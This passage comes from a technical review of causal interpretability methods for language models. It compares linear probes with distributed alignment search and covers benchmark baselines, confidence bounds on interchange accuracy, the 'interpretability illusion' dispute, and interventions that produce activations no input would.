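where u is the probe's direction and μ_opposite is the average component among training inputs with the opposite carry. As a control, it moved the activation equally far along three random directions perpendicular to u. On 73 problems, the probe's direction raised the log-probability of the predicted answer, relative to the original one, by 0.004 more than the random directions in one version and by 0.002 less in the other. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

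This result is weaker than it looks. The study steered at three tokens, and at one of them, two-thirds of the way through the written reasoning, the probes scored only 57% and 61%, so there was hardly anything to steer with. If the model stores the carry across several tokens or layers, a change at a single site would also miss it. Boundless DAS failed on the same variable, as described earlier, so the test doesn't show that a better objective would have found the direction.

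Other steering experiments have similar results and limits. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered a truth value perfectly, but steering along its direction had no consistent effect at small doses (up to 8.6% of the activation's typical length). *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction for correct answers, including a probe's weights and the difference of means, and none reliably improved success on new questions. Three of the seven were small trained modules, one of which raised its reward in training but did no better than a random direction on 12 held-out tasks. Training on the output doesn't guarantee a useful direction either, although 12 tasks are very few.

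What a probe reads and what a model uses can be related. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how much of the gradient of the model's loss lies in a probe's subspace. They compared this with the share in a random subspace of the same size, then subtracted the result for a probe trained on random labels. In Pythia-1B, the difference was positive in about 90% of measurements from training step 64 onward, across layers and twelve linguistic properties. Probe subspaces usually contain more of the gradient than chance would predict, so a probe is a reasonable place to start looking for a causal direction.

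### What probes are good for

Training a probe takes much less compute than DAS because it never runs the model's upper layers. Once the activations are stored, training is an ordinary regression, and the carry study fitted 7,744 probes across layers, tokens and digit positions. A probe also needs only the variable's value for each input, so the investigator doesn't have to write an algorithm, build pairs, or work out what the model should output after a swap.

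Probes can also find information that the model holds but does not use on the task. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models yes-or-no questions whose prompts contradict common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. The models gave the answer that the prompt supports in only 35% to 53% of cases. A linear probe trained only on questions where the evidence agrees with common sense still recovered that answer in at least 97% of cases. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 30 to 36 points lower.

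A standard DAS dataset would exclude many of these questions because the models answer them incorrectly. When Ding and Zhang changed the activation's component along one direction in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose by at most 2.5 points. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of the model's wrong answers. Yet in a test on 30 pairs, deleting the same direction almost eliminated the difference between the model's predictions for a question and for its reversed version. The direction seems to contribute to the computation but not to determine the answer by itself.

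Sometimes it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Shen and colleagues give the example of privacy. A probe identified the speaker from the activations of the speech model wav2vec2 with 94.5% balanced accuracy, so anyone with access to those activations could do the same, even if the model doesn't use the speaker's identity.

Which method to choose depends on the question:

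| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | Can a linear classifier recover the variable from this activation? |
| Removal of probe directions | Does the model do worse without the information that the probe reads? |
| Gradient | Which small changes to this activation would alter the output most? |
| DAS | Is there a subspace whose exchange gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts? |

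Researchers can also run probes at every layer and token first, then run DAS only at the promising sites. This can miss a site where the variable is readable only in combination with something else, so it makes sense to include a few sites with low probe scores.

After a search with k = 1, it also helps to project held-out activations onto the DAS direction and see whether the variable's values separate. If the projections for different values overlap heavily while the IIA is high, the swap is probably not copying the variable as the hypothesis assumes.

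## Testing whether the subspace carries only the intended variable

DAS returns a subspace even when the model has no such variable, and a subspace that does carry the variable may carry others as well. Four tests help to tell these cases apart:

1. Measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in training, then on new entities and new templates.
2. Repeat the swaps with a random subspace of the same dimension.
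3. Work out how often the output would match the label if the swap did nothing.
4. Ask the model about other variables and check that its answers stay the same.

### New pairs, new entities, new templates

Held-out pairs are a weak test on their own because they share inputs with the training pairs. A hundred cities make 9,900 ordered pairs. If we hold out a random fifth of them, each city still appears in about 158 training pairs, so the subspace could pass the test by fitting something peculiar to those hundred cities.

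*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with two splits. One uses half of the entities for training and others for testing, with the same prompt templates throughout. The other divides the templates between training and testing and keeps the entities the same. The benchmark includes 3,552 cities, with 150 templates for them, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

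On the entity split, subspaces for a city's country in Llama2-7B's early layers failed on unseen cities, while those from about layer 8 onward worked. Early activations contain little besides the tokens of the name, so the search had probably fitted particular names in those layers.

New templates can also show whether the model relies on the subspace alone. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces for the position of the correct option in Gemma-2, froze them, and changed the option labels. When both prompts used lowercase letters, every swap gave the right answer. When only the source prompt used digits, 92% to 96% of swaps did. When only the base prompt used digits, the rate fell to 45% to 49%, although the model answers 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The subspace seems to hold the position in a form that doesn't depend on the source's labels, but the model doesn't rely on it alone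 when it has to answer with a digit. Changing the labels only in the source would not have revealed this.

### What a useless swap would score

A random subspace of k dimensions contains, on average, a fraction k/d of the squared length of the difference between two activations of width d. For k = 16 and d = 4,096, this is 0.4%. Swapping this part hardly changes the activation, so the model nearly always repeats its answer to the base. The random subspace's score is then about the share of pairs whose label equals the base's answer, which we can count in the dataset. If it scores much higher, something is wrong with the data or the code, or k is so large that almost any k-dimensional subspace would work.

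In all three models that Muratore and Mathis tested, random subspaces scored 33% for the option position in the MIB benchmark. The three kinds of pair described earlier explain this score, since the label matches the base's own answer only in the kind where just the letters differ. For the continent of a city, random subspaces scored 61% or 62%. Half of the prompts ask about another attribute, so an intervention that changes nothing is correct for them. The remaining 11 or 12 points presumably come from pairs of cities on the same continent.

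These floors change how the DAS scores compare. As in the Alpaca heat maps, we can rescale each score, here as its share of the distance from the floor to 100%:

| Variable in Llama-3.1 8B | Random subspace | DAS | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option position, simple questions | 33% | 77% | 66% |
| Carry in addition | 26% | 54% | 38% |
| Continent of a city | 62% | 75% | 34% |

The continent looks almost as well localised as the option position until we take the floor into account.

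We have to train a subspace on a control task, as in CausalGym, or on an untrained network to measure how much of a score comes from the search's ability to fit arbitrary labels. A random subspace can't be used for this because it isn't trained.

### Changing the country but not the language

The fourth test is whether the swap changes anything else. If a subspace carries only a city's country, swapping it between Paris and Tokyo should make the model say that Paris is in Japan, but it should still say that people in Paris speak French.

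Huang and colleagues turned this into two scores. Cause is the share of pairs on which a question about the target attribute gets the source's value. Isolate is the share on which a question about another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over all the other attributes. The Disentangle score is the average of the two:

Disentangle = (Cause + Isolate) / 2

Suppose the source is "Tokyo is a large city" and the base prompts ask for the country, language and continent of Paris. The table scores four possible swaps on these three questions:

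| What the swap copies | Country | Language | Continent | Cause | Isolate | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the country | Japan | French | Europe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Country and language | Japan | Japanese | Europe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The whole activation | Japan | Japanese | Asia | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | France | French | Europe | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A Disentangle score of 0.5 therefore doesn't indicate success, and it's best to report Cause and Isolate separately. The two usually trade off. As Huang and colleagues swapped more dimensions, Cause generally rose and Isolate fell.

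Ordinary DAS, as they ran it, trained only for Cause. Nothing in that objective discourages the search from copying the language along with the country. Multi-task DAS adds a loss for each of the m other attributes:

L = L_cause + (1/m) × Σ L_isolate

Each term is the usual cross-entropy after a swap. For a question about the country of Paris, the label is "Japan", and for a question about its language, the label is "French". Dividing by m gives the other attributes together the same weight as the target.

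In Llama2-7B, averaged over the five kinds of entity, the extra losses raised the Disentangle score from 56.5% to 60.1% on new entities and from 57.3% to 65.6% on new templates. These scores are slightly too high because they come from the layer that did best on the test data. Principal components scored about 39% on both splits, and features from a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6% on new entities and 46.8% on new templates. Both methods scored lower than leaving the model unchanged would. The autoencoder may have scored poorly partly because it reconstructs activations imperfectly, which loses information even before the swap.

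Some attributes were hard to separate. Intervening on the subspace that ordinary DAS found for the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task training largely fixed such cases, but it could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods in the study had trouble with these same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model.

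A correct subspace might not always pass this test. If the model infers a city's language from its country, then changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese. A low Isolate score could then mean that the causal model lacks an arrow from country to language, and the investigator should try adding one. This explanation is less plausible for latitude and longitude, since neither determines the other.

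### DAS and its rivals on MIB

MIB, the 2025 benchmark that is the source of many scores in earlier sections, compares methods on a wider range of variables. Its causal-variable track has five tasks: two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, grade-school science questions, a reduced version of RAVEL, and sentences in which one of two named people gives something away and the model has to name the recipient. The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, each used only on tasks where it is at least 75% accurate.

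Three of DAS's rivals learn a mask that selects which coordinates to swap. They differ in the coordinates, which are neurons, principal components or sparse-autoencoder features. The fourth swaps the full vector, as in whole-state patching. The table shows the IIA in Llama-3.1 8B, in percent, averaged over layers:

| Variable | Full vector | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | DAS |
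|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, simple questions | 77 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 94 |
| Option position, simple questions | 46 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 77 |
| Answer letter, science questions | 68 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 88 |
| Option position, science questions | 47 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 74 |
| Carry in addition | 35 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 54 |
| Continent of a city | 53 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 75 |
| Country of a city | 47 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 58 |
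| Language of a city | 47 | 58 | 53 | 55 | 63 |

DAS leads in every row. It also leads in Gemma-2 except on the carry, where it scored 31% and the neuron mask scored 33%, both not far above the random baseline of 26%. Sparse-autoencoder features never beat plain neurons in either model, which is disappointing for a method meant to produce better units.

DAS's 58% for country is not much better than the score of a swap that did nothing, which would be at least 50% because half of the RAVEL prompts call for no change. Swapping the full vector scores below 50% for both country and language because it overwrites everything about the city.

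The benchmark has a public leaderboard. Participants upload a trained map, its inverse and the coordinates that hold the variable, and MIB scores them on a private test set. Its organisers' most recent results appear in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). One team entered the causal-variable track, with two extensions of DAS. Both pass the features through a tanh function during training, which squeezes them into the range −1 to 1, and the larger one adds a small neural network.

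In Llama-3.1, the simpler extension raised the average IIA from 75% to 84% for the continent, from 58% to 70% for the country and from 63% to 72% for the language. The larger extension did about as well on these three. Gains on the other tasks were smaller, and on the carry the simpler extension scored 53%, one point below DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible map can find variables that the model doesn't have, and ask for more controls before crediting the improvement to better localisation.

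The leaderboard had no arithmetic entries when Muratore and Mathis wrote their paper. They found that different versions of the benchmark paper give different arithmetic scores, and used the version they could reproduce from the released code. How a new method compares with the published carry scores may therefore depend on which version they come from.

### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

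An IIA of 0.80 may mean that swaps fail occasionally on every kind of input, or that they always work on most inputs and never on the rest. In the second case, the hypothesis may be right for a part of the task that we can describe.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (May 2026), the study of GPT-2's logic task described earlier, offers a way to find that part. Li and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
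2. Find a candidate site for the variable, with DAS or another method.
3. Swap between every two inputs in a sample, in both directions, and connect the two if both swaps give the counterfactual label. Then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Finding the largest such group exactly would take too long, so the algorithm starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and adds others one at a time.
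4. Train a classifier to predict an input's group, and check that the groups hold up on new inputs.

In the logic task, "(A and B) or C", the site that partly matched the final answer split the inputs into two groups, one where "A and B" was always false and one where it was always true. Swaps worked within each group but often failed between them. Success within the second group is weak evidence, because the final answer is always true when "A and B" is true, so even a useless swap would appear to work. The split itself was still informative because it followed the value of "A and B".

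Li and colleagues added "A and B" to the causal model as a variable and searched again. DAS found it almost perfectly at one site and only partly at an earlier one. Grouping the inputs at the earlier site suggested that A was a separate variable. Starting from only the final answer, they recovered the intermediate steps. The sites also indicate that the model computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)", which testing its ordinary answers could not have shown.

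In the second case, the prompt has ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer", then a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the name. When Li and colleagues swapped whole activations at layer 15, only 24% of the input pairs were connected. The well-explained group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. The model apparently uses position near the ends of the list and something else in the middle.

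A classifier given only the statement's position selected new inputs on which the IIA was 90%. One that used sparse-autoencoder features of the activation reached 98%, so the activation contains information about when the position mechanism applies. Reports of a high IIA within a selected group need to include the group's size, since discarding more inputs can always raise the IIA.

In the third case, Li and colleagues trained multi-task DAS to isolate the language of a city in Llama-3.1 8B, but its IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%. About 10% of the input pairs were connected. The densely connected groups were English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%, and swaps between languages mostly failed. They conclude that the training kept the other attributes unchanged by collapsing the language into a few coarse clusters.

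I think the result also fits a simpler explanation, that the subspace has no effect. When two cities share a language, the counterfactual label is the base's own answer, so even a subspace that does nothing gets it right. The groups would then show which languages are most common in the data. To rule this out, we would have to compare the 10% with the share of pairs that already have the same language. Under either explanation, the subspace fails as an account of language. It could still have a Disentangle score above 50%, because leaving the other attributes unchanged counts for half.

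### How certain is an IIA?

Most papers report IIA as a single number, although it is an estimate from a finite sample of pairs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies standard statistical guarantees to such scores. For n independent pairs, the true IIA lies within the following distance of the measured one, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a margin of 0.05 requires 738 pairs, and a margin of 0.02 requires 4,612. With 50 pairs, the margin is 0.19. An exact binomial interval is often narrower, especially when the IIA is near 0 or 1.

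The formula assumes that the investigator fixes n in advance. In practice, people look at the score after a hundred swaps and decide whether to continue, which gives a lucky streak more chances to end the experiment. Asiaee uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, so the investigator may stop at any time. Trying many candidates and keeping the best also makes the ordinary interval too optimistic. A simple correction divides δ by the number of candidates. The table gives the resulting margins at 95% confidence:

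| Pairs | n fixed in advance | Checked after every pair | Best of 100 candidates, n fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

These margins don't depend on the scores, so they are wider than necessary when nearly every swap succeeds. A betting confidence sequence can be narrower in that case because it uses the scores' small variance. For each possible value of the true IIA, it tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value, and rules the value out once that money has grown by a factor of 1/δ, or twentyfold at 95% confidence.

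Asiaee tried both kinds of sequence on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanation was a smaller network that kept 256 of the original 512 neurons in one layer, and its measured IIA was 0.99. The betting sequence needed 64 swaps to establish that the true IIA was at least 0.90, while the simpler sequence needed 1,141.

To compare two explanations, it helps to test both on the same swaps and compute an interval for the difference in their scores. In one comparison, the scores differed by 0.033. This was less than the simple margin of 0.067 but more than the betting margin of 0.016, so only the betting interval showed which explanation was better.

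The guarantee applies only to the kind of swap that the investigator sampled. The explanation with an IIA of 0.99 had that score when each of its neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped. When the chance was 50%, its IIA was 0.69. For DAS, changing the mix of random and minimal pairs could have a similar effect, so an interval is of little use without a description of the pairs.

Asiaee's experiments cover the digit network and circuits in GPT-2, not DAS subspaces, but the method works for any score between 0 and 1. The main obstacle to using it with DAS is that the pairs must be independent. If 1,000 pairs all come from the same 50 prompts, the real uncertainty can be much larger than the formula gives. We can avoid this by drawing fresh prompts for every pair. With a small dataset, we can instead resample whole prompts and measure how much the IIA varies.

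### Testing the score itself

A precise IIA is of little use if wrong explanations also score well. We rarely know the right explanation for a language model, so *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests more than thirty metrics on ten systems for which the right explanation is known. These include a simulated gas, a predator-prey model, logic circuits, a 1970s microprocessor and a small transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, the researchers wrote a correct high-level explanation and several broken ones, then checked which metrics could tell them apart.

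Metrics based on interventions did best overall. Six further experiments each contained a subtle flaw that ordinary observation would miss or that appeared only under particular interventions. IIA detected two of the six flaws. It compares only final outputs, so an explanation can have a perfect IIA even when its intermediate variables do not match the system's. It also does not intervene on the parts of the system that are irrelevant according to the explanation.

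Méloux and colleagues propose a different score, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), which detected all six flaws. CAE measures the average distance between the values the explanation predicts after an intervention and the real system's values, once those are translated into the explanation's terms. The interventions can set several variables at once. Some also add noise to the parts that the explanation leaves out, and any effect of this noise on the result counts as an error. Without the noise, CAE missed two of the six flaws.

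CAE doesn't carry over directly to a DAS search. The part of the activation outside the subspace contains the rest of the prompt, which the model needs, so adding noise there would make even a correct explanation fail. A rough equivalent is to replace everything outside the subspace with values from a source prompt that differs only in ways that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, such as its wording. If the answer changes, the hypothesis is incomplete. CAE also takes the translation between system and explanation as given, so a sufficiently contrived translation could still pass.

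In most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to distinguish a correct explanation from a broken one. A narrow confidence interval requires far more, because measuring a score precisely is harder than detecting a large flaw. Rare flaws also require more interventions to detect. If an explanation fails on 5% of interventions, we need 59 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and if it fails on 1%, we need 299. Méloux and colleagues confirmed this pattern in transformers that rank the tokens of a sequence. The planted error appeared only when the first token was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed to detect it grew in proportion to the sequence's length.

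## Whether a subspace can work through a pathway the model leaves unused

The tests so far check whether a swap produces the right outputs, but a swap could pass them through a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can find such pathways, and called the result an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed DAS rejected that label, and part of the disagreement is still unresolved.

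### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Swapping a direction changes the output only if the direction has both separation and sensitivity. Makelov and colleagues noticed that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated, perpendicular parts, which they call disconnected and dormant. The disconnected part varies with the input, but no later layer uses it. The dormant part would affect the output if it changed, but it has the same value on every input.

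Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the number. Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and their difference is (4, 0, 4). We now swap along u = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), an equal mix of the first two units:

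1. The amount of the difference along u is 4/√2.
2. Multiplying this by u gives (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to the base activation gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network outputs the source's number although the third unit still holds the base's. Other swaps show how odd this is:

| What the swap copies | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
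| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mix of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Copying both units doesn't change the output, but copying only one direction within their plane produces exactly the right output. This swap turns part of the difference in the first unit into a value of the second unit. If α is the angle between the direction and the first unit, the effect is proportional to cos α × sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. The DAS loss is the same for this direction as for the third unit, because both give the right output for every pair.

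We could also describe the same network as carrying x along two perpendicular mixes whose effects normally cancel out. Swapping along the first mix changes the output by +4. Swapping along the second, (1/√2, −1/√2, 0), gives (3, −2, 1) and an output of −3, which is a change of −4. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in a real model, but they doubt that near-perfect cancellation is common.

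### The test on GPT-2

The MLP blocks of a language model contain many directions that don't affect the block's output. In GPT-2 Small, each block expands a vector of 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, then multiplies these by an output matrix that brings them back to 768. The matrix therefore maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a task, also part of MIB, where the model has to name who receives a gift. If Mary and John are out shopping and John hands over some milk, the model has to answer "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced the mechanism in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). At the last token, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP block in layer 8 lies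 between the two groups but seemed to contribute little.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction among this block's hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They tested the directions on new names, objects and places in a new sentence template. The two prompts in each test pair differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap makes the model answer "John".

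Their main measure is the fractional logit difference decrease. If D is the log-odds of the right name against the wrong one,

decrease = 1 − D after the swap / D before the swap

A decrease of 0% means no change, and at 100% the two names are equally likely. Above 100% the wrong name is more likely, and a negative value means that the odds in favor of the right name have risen. The average D is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A 50% decrease lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a considerable change but leaves the top answer the same. Another measure is how often the model gives the wrong name after the swap.

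| What the swap copies | Decrease | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its read part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its unread part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unread part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

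The MLP direction behaves much like the mix in the toy network. It loses about 70% of its effect without its unread part, although that part has no effect alone. The two name orders are also much easier to tell apart along the unread part than along the read part. The two parts have lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix the theory predicts.

The direction in the residual stream keeps about 90% of its effect. Some later component reads every direction there, so the researchers had to define "read" more narrowly. They used the 192 dimensions that three of the name-copying heads can read when they decide where to attend. The direction has a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient of these heads' attention to the two names, and the heads known to write the position signal are the only ones that write it there. (It also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, a pattern that the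 next section explains.)

A larger subspace has the same problem. With 100 dimensions in the MLP block, the decrease was 62%, but it fell to 17% when the swap treated the read and unread parts of each direction as separate directions. In the residual stream, the same change barely affected the decrease (190% before, 200% after).

Probably the strongest evidence comes from an MLP block with random weights. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on its hidden units and added the change caused by each swap to the output of the real block. This direction reduced the log-odds even more than the one in the real block. A random block hasn't learned anything about the order of names, so the direction must work because of where the block is in the network.

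Makelov et al. expect the illusion in most MLP blocks that lie between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and one that reads it. The block receives the feature as part of its input, so its activations vary with the feature along some directions that its output matrix ignores. That matrix can also produce any vector in the residual stream, including the one that the later component reads. They demonstrated the illusion on only two tasks, so their claim that it is common is still largely a prediction.

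### The link to editing facts

The other task was factual recall in GPT2-XL. DAS found directions in the MLP blocks that changed the model's answers, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Again, the effect disappeared when the unread part of the direction was removed or when the swap copied all the hidden units.

These swaps closely resemble ROME, a method for editing facts that adds a rank-one matrix abᵀ to a block's output matrix W. For hidden units h, the two interventions change the block's output by

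edit: (b·h) a

swap along v: (v·(h_s − h_b)) W v

A one-dimensional swap and a rank-one edit both add a multiple of one fixed vector, and a projection onto one direction sets the size of that multiple. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every such swap between two prompts, some rank-one edit changes the block's output at that token in the same way. Conversely, they could approximate ROME's edits with a slightly more general subspace intervention, and the match was close in layers 20 to 35. When the unread part was removed, these interventions scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer.

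An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, so its success doesn't show that the fact was there. This would explain why Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the test, the experiments and the word "illusion".

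The test would classify the third unit of the toy network as an illusion, although everyone agrees that it is a correct answer. The unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and the output reads only along (0, 2, 1), so the direction splits into a read part of (0, 0.4, 0.2) and an unread part of (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping the read part alone adds 4 × 0.2 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16) to the base, which raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The correct direction therefore keeps only 20% of its effect.

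This calculation uses the read part at its own length, which is 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that the code for the GPT-2 experiment rescales the part to length one, and they expect this to make the loss even larger. In fact, rescaling removes the loss. The patched activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. But the rescaled test isn't useful here either, as we can see by applying both versions to the mix of the first two units:

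| Direction | Full direction | Read part, own length | Read part, length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Mix of the first two units | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the part of the suspicious direction that the output reads does better than the corresponding part of the correct direction. When both parts are rescaled to length one, they are identical, because the output reads only one direction. The objection therefore holds for the toy network, but the 20% figure doesn't carry over to the GPT-2 results. In GPT-2, the MLP block's output matrix reads 768 dimensions, so the rescaled test can tell directions apart.

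The next objection is that the search in the MLP block failed. Its IIA was only 4.2%, in a model that gets about 92% of these sentences right, while the Alpaca study had reached about 85% even on new kinds of prompts. Anyone who judged the search by its IIA would have concluded that the block doesn't hold the variable. Wu and colleagues also show that the logit measure can exaggerate effects. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, although the probability has barely changed.

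This warning is right in general, but GPT-2 starts from odds of about 33 to 1, so a decrease of 46.7% is substantial here. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a signal, so changing one of them may not flip the answer. The reply's experiments support this. Searches in single attention heads of layer 8 all gave an IIA of about 0%, even in the two heads that earlier work identified as carrying the position signal. A low IIA in one component is therefore weak evidence that it is irrelevant. The low score still means that DAS, judged by its usual measure, did not report a false success on this task.

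In the factual-recall experiment, the swaps did flip answers, but Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. This test can confirm only the algorithm "return the source's answer", and a direction that achieves it may not work for any other fact. Neither experiment shows a direction that reaches a high IIA on new pairs and depends on an unread part, which would be much stronger evidence against DAS.

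The deeper disagreement is about geometry. The toy network's inputs produce only activations of the form (x, 0, x), and this line has a component along the unread first unit. Real activations also vary along directions that the next layer ignores, and there is no reason to expect otherwise. Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in the MLP block will be common, but consider them an ordinary feature of distributed representations.

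We can also exchange the roles in the toy network by rotating its axes. If the mix of the first two units becomes one axis, we can choose the other two axes so that one is disconnected and the other dormant. The mix then looks like the one true carrier of x. Makelov and colleagues point this out and answer that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to combine MLP units with the residual stream. They add that a model's components seem to do different jobs, so explanations should follow the boundaries between them.

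### What remains disputed

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they obtained an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. Makelov and colleagues accept that DAS can find faithful directions. They also concede that nobody has a settled definition of the true mechanistic explanation, so they can't strictly rule out subspaces that cancel. Wu and colleagues call the criticism extremely valuable, and concede that IIA has limitations and that logit-based measures deserve consideration.

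Researchers still disagree about what to call an effect that the model doesn't produce on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues think it gives a misleading picture of the computation, while Wu and colleagues think a well-supported case would reveal latent causal structure. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, whole-state patching can't settle this disagreement, but it can measure how much of an effect the network itself produces at a site.

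The GPT-2 results are evidence that swapping the MLP direction can shift the answer, but not that GPT-2 uses this direction to keep track of the order of names. Researchers usually use DAS results as evidence for the second kind of claim.

### Activations that no input produces

The toy network never computes the patched activation (3, 2, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied this problem more generally in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the activations of one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues proved that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes always contain the patched point. For DAS, the axes are the rotated ones, so meeting this condition would require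 every value inside the subspace to occur naturally with every value outside it.

They also measured such divergence in real models, for Boundless DAS on the price-tagging task and for two other methods in Llama-3-8B. One adds the difference between two class averages, and the other replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one cloud have to move to match another cloud. For all three methods, altered activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

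Divergence alone does not prove that a result is false. Swapping the correct third unit in the toy network gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. This is harmless because the mismatch is in the first unit, and the output does not depend on that unit. Grant and colleagues consider a divergence harmless to a claim about a computation if removing it would not change the result for any of the activations in question. The same divergence can still undermine a claim about the intermediate steps.

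Divergence is harmful (they call it pernicious) when it activates a hidden pathway. Their example has three hidden units that output zero whenever their input is negative. The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is positive. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the average activations of the two classes:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
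| A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention makes both B examples count as A. The first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input, while the second uses unit 1, as a real A example does. The outputs alone don't show this difference, so they make the intervention look like a complete success.

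Intervening through a hidden pathway can also have side effects in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, C, and a number that represents the context. After the intervention on the first B example, the network switches to C once this number exceeds 0.75. Without an intervention, the number has to exceed at least 1.25. An experiment that only used contexts below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

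Their remedy is to add a second loss to DAS. For each swap, they average natural activations in which all the variables already have the values that the patched activation should have. If h_new is the patched activation and h_CL is this average (CL stands for "counterfactual latent"), the loss is

L_CL = ½ ‖h_new − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h_CL)

L = L_DAS + ε L_CL

In the toy network, the target for x = 5 is (5, 0, 5). The squared distance from this target is 24 for the mix of the first two units, 16 for the third unit, and zero for the direction (1/√2, 0, 1/√2), along which the activations naturally vary. The loss is therefore lowest for a direction that reproduces a real activation.

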